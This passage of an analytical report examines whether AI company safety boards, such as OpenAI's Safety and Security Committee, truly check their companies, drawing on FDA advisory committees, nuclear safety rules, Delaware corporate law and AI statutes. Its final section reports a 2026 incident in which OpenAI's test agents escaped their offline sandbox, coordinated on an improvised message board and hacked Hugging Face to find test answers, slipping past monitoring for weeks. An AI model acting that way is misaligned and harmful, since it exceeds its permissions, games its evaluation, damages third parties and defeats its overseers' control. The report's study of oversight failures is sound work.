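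The board's statutory basis helped it thirty years later. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to the department's plants and staff. The board's right of access came from Congress, which amended the law in December 2019 to require "prompt and unfettered access". If a company restricted a board it had set up itself, the restriction might well stand.

Congress protected the existence of both nuclear bodies and made them harder to ignore quietly, but it gave neither an approval right, so the decision stayed with the officials they advised. On paper, OpenAI's SSC has more power than either because it can halt a release, but its existence is less protected and its work is less public.

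### Whether legal independence survives in practice

Statutes can also fail to deliver the independence they promise. In a second study, *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Hanretty and Koop tested whether regulatory agencies with stronger legal protection are more independent in practice. Political pressure is hard to observe directly, so they adapted a measure from research on central banks and looked at how often agency heads lost their posts, particularly around changes of government. Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent by this measure.

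An earlier study, Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), was less encouraging. It compared sixteen Western European regulators and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The two results are compatible, because legal protection can make independence more likely on average even if many individual agencies have more or less of it than would be expected from their statutes.

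Neither study settles the question for companies. An agency head may keep the job by never annoying the government, which would count as independence in Hanretty and Koop's data. Countries that write strong protections into law may also be ones where ministers would have left regulators alone anyway. Most importantly, all these regulators had some basis in law, so the studies compare stronger legal protections with weaker ones, not statutes with private charters. The studies still count against the view that wording never matters because the powerful always get their way.

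### How far Delaware lets a company bind itself

A corporation has several bosses, whereas Baker and colleagues imagined only one. Managers answer to directors, directors answer to shareholders, and some shareholders may hold rights that the others can't take away. The best reply to the sceptics is that a company can therefore require the consent of someone with no interest in hurrying a release before anyone withdraws a safety board's powers.

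The certificate of incorporation is the most secure place for those powers because, under Delaware law, directors generally cannot amend it without a shareholder vote. If the certificate attaches a power to a special class of shares, the holders of that class must also approve any amendment that would damage their rights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of this kind, although its 2023 terms also gave shareholders a way to bypass the trustees. A company can sometimes avoid special rights by merging, so the certificate needs to cover mergers too.

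Outsiders who receive directors' powers through the certificate also take on directors' duties. If an outside scientist vetoed a release, shareholders who lost money as a result might sue the scientist. Companies that want independent experts to accept such a role will probably have to insure them.

Contracts used to be a riskier way to give outsiders power over a company. In February 2024 a Delaware judge invalidated much of an agreement that required Moelis & Company, an investment bank, to get its founder's approval for a long list of major decisions. The judge found that the agreement left the directors too little authority to do their job, although the bank could have put similar terms in its certificate of incorporation.

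The legislature changed the law within months. Since August 2024 a company has been able to promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the approval of people or bodies named in the contract, who do not have to be directors. A laboratory incorporated in Delaware could now agree with a shareholder not to start any hazardous experiment without an outside panel's consent. The contract that OpenAI promised California it would sign with the nonprofit that owns part of it seems to fit this pattern.

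A contract constrains a company only as long as the other party is willing to enforce it and doesn't agree to amend it. Making the company a public benefit corporation doesn't solve this problem, because only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue the directors for neglecting its public purpose. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

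Delaware law allows a company to protect its safety board from managers, and even from directors. It offers much less protection if the managers, directors and shareholders all want the same thing. In a young company whose founders manage the business and control the votes, the three groups may be largely the same people.

### When breaking a published promise breaks the law

Disclosure laws bring in an enforcer whom the company did not choose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. The attorney general can seek penalties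 of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 can give legal force to a safety board that a company chooses to describe in its framework, though it doesn't require one. If the framework says that the company won't release a model without the board's approval, releasing one anyway breaks the law. The company could avoid the violation by changing the framework first, and it would then have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

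A $1 million penalty would hardly influence the hypothetical chief executive, who was weighing a delay costing $1.5 billion against credibility worth $1 billion. The law may have more effect through publicity. Outsiders had a one in five chance of discovering that the company had overruled its committee, but an investigation could make the whole story public.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and Not For Private Gain identified several ways in which it promises less than the older *Preparedness Framework*. The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one is largely about models it deploys externally. The newer one says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input", whereas the older one commits it to working with third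 parties on evaluations. The newer framework also omits the older one's provision for stopping development when a model reaches critical capability.

The European Union comes closer to asking for a safety board. Its AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those that could do serious damage across society. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Under it, a company assigns oversight of these risks to a board committee or a suitable independent body, such as a council. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways.

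Fines under the AI Act are large enough to affect the calculation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. Even a one in three chance of that fine would offset the $500 million that the invented chief executive stood to gain. However, these fines are for breaching the Act, and overruling a committee might not by itself be a breach. The code also lets companies give the committee oversight of risk management without a veto over releases.

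Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act, the main Western laws on frontier AI in force in December 2026, makes a safety board compulsory. China has a related requirement, under measures that took effect in December 2023. Organisations working in fields including AI must set up an ethics review committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee covers research ethics in general and reviews projects before they begin, as an institutional review board does. Each organisation appoints its own committee.

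### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the US House on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. In mid-November legislators were still debating how to regulate AI, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

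The bill would apply to the few companies that develop the most powerful models. One co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, emphasised transparency and independent assessments in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the government could also restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary who issued the order would have to justify it. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

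At that rate, 150 days of defiance would cost $1.5 billion for a single violation. This would give a company's safety board some influence even if the bill gave it no new powers, because the government might ask to see the board's written warning first. But the bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, which might well rule out a state law requiring every developer to have a safety board.

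### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that houses the SSC, and OpenAI's for-profit company. The suit followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A year earlier, when Bonta accepted OpenAI's restructuring, he had said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He now accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

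The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general California laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The other claim is for public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing put anyone with a connected computer at risk, and that the company should have to stop it.

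Neither is a claim for breach of the 2025 agreement. Bonta could still use the agreement as evidence of what OpenAI had promised, but he can win without showing that anyone bypassed the SSC or broke the safety clauses. This may have been the easier course, because whether OpenAI's public statements were true is a simpler question than whether the committee's powers covered models under test, which lawyers could argue about for months.

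OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

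The state wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The size of the penalties will depend heavily on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted every Californian whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either sum.

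The case lends some support to both sides of the argument. The state is trying to hold OpenAI to public assurances that no statute made it give, which suggests that private promises can bind. It is relying on consumer law, which long predates safety frameworks. Sceptics can reply that the enforcer is still a public official using statutes, and that the suit came four months after the attack. A court can punish a company for a false promise and order it to behave better, but a safety board is supposed to act before the harm.

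The case also depends heavily on one official's choices. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the 2025 agreement in light of evidence from the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The coalition was not a party to the agreement and had no obvious way to enforce it, and another attorney general might have taken no action on the same evidence.

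### An industry authority without a law behind it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working on a body that would set standards for all three. OpenAI confirmed this on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had at first wanted federal oversight. They are basing the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

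An industry body could hold every company to the same tests, which a single company's safety board can't do. The hypothetical chief executive refused the $1.5 billion delay partly because competitors would win customers in the meantime. If competitors faced the same tests, a delay would cost each company less, and companies would have reason to keep more of their promises.

FINRA is a private nonprofit organisation that writes rules for its members, inspects them, fines them and can bar people from the industry. Its power comes from federal law, not from its members' agreement. Congress authorised such associations in 1938, and brokerage firms that deal with the public must generally belong to one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA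 from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

A firm that leaves FINRA therefore gives up most of its business. An AI company that left a voluntary authority would lose the authority's endorsement but could keep selling its models. In Baker and colleagues' terms, FINRA membership is worth nearly as much as the firm itself, while membership of an AI authority would be worth only as much as customers, insurers or governments valued it. The White House accord has much the same weakness.

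Competition law is also an obstacle, because a court might treat an agreement between rival companies to delay their products as an illegal restraint of trade, even if their reason was safety. Federal supervision gives FINRA some protection from such claims. An AI authority without a statute might therefore only publish tests and let each company decide what to do about a bad result, which would make it an adviser.

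The Council on Foreign Relations suggested in July that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA, and that its design would determine whether it worked. The most important design choices would be compulsory membership and oversight by a government agency, and the companies cannot make either without Congress.

### What would decide between the two answers

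Sceptics are right that a safety board is not a real check if it rests only on a management decision or an ordinary board resolution, because the company can overrule it whenever the benefit outweighs the damage to its reputation. They are probably also right about boards with stronger legal documents if everyone entitled to enforce those documents wants a release the board opposes to go ahead. But a board can be a real check without a statute if the company needs an independent party's consent to change the board's powers, and that party can go to court if the company ignores them.

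An expensive refusal would be the best test. Sceptics would find it hard to explain why a company obeyed a board that used its approval right to block a release, if the delay cost far more than any plausible reputational damage from overriding the board and the company complied because its lawyers said it had to. A court order enforcing a board's decision before a release would be stronger evidence still. The sceptics would have the stronger case if the company instead narrowed the board's remit a month before the decision, or if the party with the right to sue agreed to waive it.

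Such a test is most likely to happen at OpenAI, because California's attorney general can ask a judge to enforce the 2025 agreement. If the company went ahead with a release that the SSC had refused, he would need to find out in time to stop it, but the agreement does not guarantee him meetings with the committee.

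## Do decision-makers follow advice they may refuse?

Decision-makers follow most of the advice they get from expert committees, even when they are free to refuse it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted in line with 78% of its advisers' votes in one large count and 88% in another. Meta has adopted roughly three-quarters of the Oversight Board's recommendations, by the board's own count. These figures can overstate the advisers' influence because they include every case in which the decision-maker already planned to do what the advisers recommended.

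### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Before deciding, it can consult a committee of outside experts, who usually discuss the evidence in public and then vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Both the vote and the decision are normally public, so researchers can compare them over many years.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, 271 of these meetings concerned approval of a new product, 78 a new use for an existing one, and 27 safety measures. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers, for example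 by turning down a product they favoured.

Daval, Teng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023). They collected the minutes of 409 meetings about prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and compared 298 votes with what the FDA did. The agency's actions matched 88% of the votes, but when it disagreed with its advisers about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than they were.

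The two results differ mainly because of when the researchers checked. Daval and colleagues checked the new drugs twice, once a year after each vote and again in November 2022:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in agreement after one year | FDA in agreement by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

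The last column leaves out eight votes that the committees later replaced with a second vote. After one year, 22 of the 30 disagreements (73%) involved drugs that the advisers supported but the FDA had not yet approved. That is close to the three-quarters in the earlier study, which also followed decisions for only a year. By November 2022 the FDA had approved most of those drugs, as well as 20 that the advisers had voted against.

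A late approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA rejected the advice, because the company may have produced better evidence since the vote. Among drugs that were approved, the typical wait was 700 days after a vote against and 74 days after a vote in favour. But the FDA seldom asked its advisers about the new evidence. It eventually approved drugs after 26 of the votes against them. It had gone back to the committee after only six of those votes, and the committee changed its mind each time.

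In a few cases the advisers asked the FDA to wait, much as the laboratory's safety board asked for another month of tests. Committees voted to hold off on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both before then. The FDA did wait on a new use for a third cancer drug, pembrolizumab, but then approved that use without consulting the committee again.

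Votes on safety measures most closely match a safety board's work, but there are few of them. The FDA followed 23 of the 26 that Daval and colleagues could compare with its actions. In the other three, it declined to take the step its advisers wanted, such as ending over-the-counter sales of a type of inhaled adrenaline. Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to disagree with its advisers over safety than over approvals.

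These counts probably overstate how often a company would follow similar advice. The FDA earns no profit from the drugs it approves, and a new drug stays off the market until the agency acts. A company deciding whether to release its own product is more like the drug manufacturer than the FDA.

The FDA also chooses when to consult its advisory committees. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for the general population. The FDA authorised it a few months later without reconvening the committee.

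*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets this pattern as strategic, with the agency avoiding reconvening committees before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. The data don't establish this, because Daval and colleagues did not measure motives. They offered more ordinary explanations for the decline, including the cost of preparing for meetings and disruption from the pandemic. Whatever the reason, the FDA consulted its advisers far less often but kept agreeing with them at much the same rate.

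### Why a high follow rate can mean little influence

Daval and colleagues gave three possible reasons for the high rate of agreement. The advisers may have persuaded the FDA, and only in that case did their advice change anything. They may have correctly predicted the FDA's decision. Or the FDA may have set up the committee in a way that favoured the decision it wanted. It has some opportunity to do this because temporary voting members join the permanent ones for particular meetings (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*).

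A board's follow rate can greatly overstate its influence. Suppose a laboratory's safety board makes 100 recommendations in a year and the director adopts 75 of them, a follow rate of 75%. But the laboratory's engineers had already planned 60 of those changes, and the director would have approved them without hearing from the board. Of the 40 recommendations the director did not already intend to follow, the director adopted 15, or 37.5%.

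A second hypothetical board makes 100 recommendations, and its director adopts 50, including 10 that were already planned. This board prevailed on 40 of the 90 contested choices, or 44%. It has a much lower follow rate than the first board but more influence.

A board can also raise its follow rate by withholding recommendations it expects the director to reject. The director rejected 25 of the first board's 100 recommendations. If the board had foreseen 20 of those rejections and withheld those recommendations, it would have made 80, and the director would have adopted 75 of them. Its follow rate would be 94%, but the laboratory would be no safer. It might be less safe, because nobody would have a record of the 20 warnings.

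The count can also miss some of a board's influence. An engineer who knows that the board will ask about a valve may replace it before the board sees the plans. The board then has nothing to recommend, although the engineer would have kept the valve if there were no board. And a simple count gives a new warning sign on a door the same weight as a cancelled experiment.

The director could make the board's influence easier to measure by writing down a provisional decision before reading its advice. Comparing this with the final decision would show how often the director had changed their mind, though not what staff had fixed before the board's review. The director could also record how much time and money each recommendation would take, since a board whose advice is followed only when it requires little of either may have little influence when a deadline is near.

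Without such records, the pattern of disagreement offers a few hints. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from its advisers when they were divided. This could mean that a united committee is harder to refuse, or that clear evidence leads the committee and the agency to the same answer. But the FDA does sometimes reject the advice of a united committee. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted against it almost unanimously, and the reaction damaged the agency's reputation.

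### Committees that know more than the sponsor

Clinical trials have advisers who are harder to ignore. In many large trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug and who a placebo. The sponsor, the company or organisation responsible for the trial, normally doesn't see each group's results until the end. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees them during the trial and can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop it.

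US regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but sponsors appoint them for many other trials. A trial may last for years, and someone has to check the results along the way in case the drug is killing people. If the sponsor did this itself, it might be tempted to adjust the trial in its own favour, and regulators and medical journals would have reason to distrust the findings.

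Sponsors usually follow these committees' recommendations for much the same reason. To check a recommendation to stop, the sponsor would have to look at the results, and it could then no longer credibly claim to be running the trial blind. If it carried on without looking, it would be exposing patients to a danger it had been warned about in writing. The doctors running the trial, the ethics boards that approved it and any injured patient's lawyer would want an explanation.

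In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser's real authority depends on the decision-maker's ignorance, and the sponsor of a blinded drug trial has chosen to be ignorant. The sponsor keeps the right to decide, but the committee is almost always the only party with information about whether the drug is causing harm. A product company could do something similar by sending test results to its safety board first. The company would lose a lot by doing this, because the managers who need the results to fix the product would have to wait for them.

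Trial leaders sometimes depart from their monitoring committee's advice. ADAPT, a trial funded by the US National Institute on Aging, was testing whether two painkillers, celecoxib and naproxen, could prevent Alzheimer's disease in about 2,500 older people. Its monitoring committee reviewed the results on 10 December 2004 and recommended continuing. A week later, results from a separate trial showed that celecoxib increased the risk of heart problems, and ADAPT's leaders suspended both drugs.

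The leaders were more cautious than their advisers and had news that the committee had not seen when it met. The case shows that the advice was not binding in practice, but it is weak evidence of what a sponsor would do if it wanted to continue with a profitable drug that the committee wanted to stop.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on posts but may refuse its recommendations, which allows a comparison of how the same company responds to each. Meta announced in 2019 that it would put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board, and it added $150 million in 2022.

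Yoshino and Lemos report that by July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, such as rewriting a rule or telling users why Meta removed their posts. Meta had wholly or partly adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations.

The binding rulings are a fairly easy test of Meta's good faith. Restoring or deleting one post takes the company almost no effort, whereas defying the board would destroy the credibility it spent $280 million on. The board hears only a tiny fraction of the cases users send it, so its rulings may matter more for the attention they bring to a rule than for their effect on the post. Meta has sometimes reversed its own decision once the board selected a case. A count of recommendations would miss this kind of influence.

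A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the board's binding rulings and its recommendations. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a speech streamed on his Facebook page. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June the board ruled that the video had to come down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts. Suspending a head of government with millions of followers would have had greater consequences for Meta than removing one video.

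The 75% figure should be treated with caution because it comes from the board itself and combines full and partial adoption. If the board asks Meta to publish a rule and apply it equally in every language, and Meta publishes it only in English, someone has to decide whether that counts as partial adoption or refusal.

Meta sometimes replies that it already does what the board has recommended. The board's published reports separate these replies from changes Meta has demonstrated with public evidence. The distinction is useful because work Meta was already doing is like the 60 recommendations that the invented laboratory's director would have carried out anyway. Applying the laboratory's proportions to Meta would be guesswork, though, because outsiders do not know what the company had already planned.

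An outside researcher could improve on the board's count by reading each recommendation, Meta's answer and the rule as it stood a year later. Two people could classify each case separately to see how far the result depends on judgment. The hardest part would be finding out what Meta had already planned to do, because most of that evidence is inside the company.

The count also omits decisions on which Meta never asked for advice. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. Because it had not requested a policy opinion, it did not have to explain refusing one. In April the board criticised the changes as hasty and asked Meta to assess their effect on human rights, but the new rules had already been in force for three months.

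These were among the most important changes to Meta's rules since the board opened, but when Meta made them, they did not affect the rate at which it followed the board's advice. A board that can choose its own subjects and must be told about major changes in advance would be harder to bypass. The FDA's committees have the same gap in their mandates.

### OpenAI's requests for delay

Much less is known about how OpenAI has treated its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, confirmed in a November 2025 interview that the committee could ask for delays but declined to say whether it ever had, citing confidentiality, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

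Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk accused them of abandoning the company's charitable origins for profit, and the judge later dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that waiting for the answer had delayed the model. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

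Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a company's press release because he was speaking in court about events he took part in. But it is one person's account of his own committee, without the documents that would show what happened.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was free to refuse. The committee has had some power to delay releases since September 2024, so "requested" may mean "instructed". If so, the two delays show that OpenAI complied with a check. The delays would be closer to successful advice if the managers agreed to wait before the committee needed to insist.

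The informal delays may be the more interesting part of the testimony. A committee can hold up a release without refusing it by saying it needs another set of test results to finish its review. Managers may accept such a request more easily than a formal objection, because nobody has to lose an argument. The results also give the committee evidence it may need later. But some of these delays may have been ordinary waits for paperwork that changed nothing about the model.

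OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. It also hasn't said whether the models changed before their release, or whether managers were already considering a delay. Outsiders don't know how many releases the committee reviewed, so they cannot estimate even roughly what share it objected to. They also don't know whether members had concerns they chose not to press.

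A later delay shows why the missing details matter. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported an explanation from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, that the model had not quite met the bar for staying within what users had authorised. It was more persistent than earlier models when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk that it would do things nobody had permitted. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns among the company's researchers, and neither account mentioned the SSC.

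The committee may have played a part in private. But if OpenAI's staff had already decided to wait, a formal request from the committee would have counted as a successful delay without changing the release date. OpenAI also faced outside pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A company under that much scrutiny might delay a model even without a safety committee.

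To judge the SSC's influence, outsiders would need to know the release date managers had planned before the committee's review and the reason for any change. OpenAI could publish this information some months after each release, when it would reveal little to competitors. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose, in its first annual report on its mission, when and how the committee used its authority.

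### A duty to explain a refusal

British nuclear law offers a middle course between advice that managers can quietly ignore and a committee that can stop them. Companies need a licence to run a nuclear site, and standard condition 13 of the licence requires them to set up a nuclear safety committee. The committee must have at least seven members, and at least five of them, including one independent of the licensee's operation, must attend every meeting.

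The committee may advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that managers reject it, but managers make the decision. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide*, revised in March 2026, tells inspectors that the licensee should not ask the committee to agree to, endorse or approve anything, because this could undermine its "purely advisory role".

Paragraph 10 of the condition requires the licensee to notify the regulator, ONR, "as soon as practicable" if it intends to reject any of the committee's advice, in whole or in part, and to give its reasons. Because this duty begins before the licensee rejects the advice, ONR may hear about the dispute while there is still time to act. The condition doesn't require the licensee to wait for a reply.

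Other parts of the condition protect the committee from being weakened without the regulator's knowledge. ONR must approve its terms of reference and any change to them, and can have a member removed by objecting to the appointment. Within 14 days of each meeting, the licensee must send ONR a full record of what the committee discussed and advised. Members can therefore assume that the regulator will read their warnings, even if the site's managers would have preferred to discuss them off the record.

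If the laboratory had such a rule, its director could still start the experiment on Friday against the board's advice, but would first have to write to a regulator explaining why the tests could not wait. A director with a sound technical reason could give it and carry on, but one who was going ahead because an investor was due to pay would be embarrassed to say so. The duty is therefore a small burden when a refusal is justified and a larger one when the reason is embarrassing, a difference that a veto cannot achieve.

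The weak point is the definition of advice. ONR counts something as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety, immediately or later, or breach the licence conditions. The licensee need not report rejecting lesser points. This spares the regulator trivial disagreements, but it gives managers a reason to argue that an awkward recommendation was only a point for consideration. Committee members might accept that label to avoid a confrontation. ONR can check the minutes, but careful wording may hide the disagreement.

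The rule could also make a follow rate harder to interpret. If a site reported no rejected advice for five years, its managers might have accepted every serious warning, or the committee might have stopped giving warnings that managers would have to report. ONR seems to recognise this problem, as its guide says that checking a licensee's compliance with the condition will not necessarily show how effective the committee is. The guide suggests that inspectors sometimes attend meetings to see how members challenge presenters.

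The UK rule and Meta's duty to answer the Oversight Board require explanations to different audiences. Meta answers in public, where journalists and users can criticise it but cannot force it to change its decision. A nuclear licensee answers to a regulator with legal powers over the site, but the public may never learn of the disagreement. A company without a regulator could publish its reasons or send them to an outside trustee, who would have time to read them if given the power to delay the decision for a week.

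## Does the body learn what it needs to know?

A board can do little about a danger it has not heard of, whether it has a veto or can only advise. People who favour advisory bodies expect staff to tell a board less once it can stop their work. People who favour external checks reply that an adviser hears only what managers choose to pass on. OpenAI had a body of each kind in the summer of 2026, when its AI agents evaded their restrictions for weeks and then attacked another company. There is no public evidence that either body knew before the attack was over.

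### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents (models that use software to carry out tasks) could hack, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. They were supposed to work separately and offline, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and around 700 joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

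The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices this and sees an agent using the message board. |
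| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test whose agents are using the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service until it fails. Responders find signs of a serious compromise, open a security incident and begin rebuilding the service, which also wipes the message board. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
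| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. OpenAI gets in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, and then to connect its agents with the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement. |

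Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery on 20 July. The week after 27 June is the most telling. Responders knew then that agents were using the service as a message board, yet on 5 July, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. They fixed the faults they could see, and the tests restarted two days later.

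Different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what had happened, and what they knew didn't fit the company's categories. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff kept quiet because a committee might halt their work. The company concluded that this kind of behaviour falls between a traditional safety incident and a traditional security incident. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that even after the attack, OpenAI at first saw the matter mainly as a security issue. A security team looks for a vulnerability to fix. Someone who studies how models behave might have asked why separate agents were cooperating, and whether they would try again once the vulnerability was fixed. NASA's managers had made a similar mistake when they treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

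A less forgiving explanation is that a warning reached OpenAI's top executives and went no further. Months before the attack, two employees emailed them to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Gary Marcus in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures. They spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen the messages. If the report is right, an adviser who depended on those executives for information would have had little chance of hearing the warning.

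OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. It has also extended its monitoring software, which scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but had not covered the tests that led to the attack. For the most severe alerts, the software pages researchers and security engineers, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company has improved its monitors with this incident in mind.

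These changes should help OpenAI's staff find out sooner. But as OpenAI describes them, the alerts go to employees, so a board member would still rely on an employee or manager to pass one on.

### When the Safety and Security Committee heard

OpenAI's statement of 21 July is the earliest public sign that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew about the incident. OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on the strict new controls it was introducing and on their impact. The company also put its review of the incident under the committee's oversight. A week later, it promised to take the review's results to both the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, its internal advisory body.

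It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the sighting in late May, the alert on 27 June or the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Not For Private Gain had read the technical report by September and still had no answer. The committee probably didn't know about the message board in early July, since the leaders handling the incident didn't. It may have known that an internal service had failed, but it would have learned very little from that.

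One reason may be that the SSC's briefings centre on major releases. A model intended for customers eventually reaches the committee because somebody wants to launch it. The research model behind the attack had no launch date, so there was no obvious point at which anyone had to bring it to the committee.

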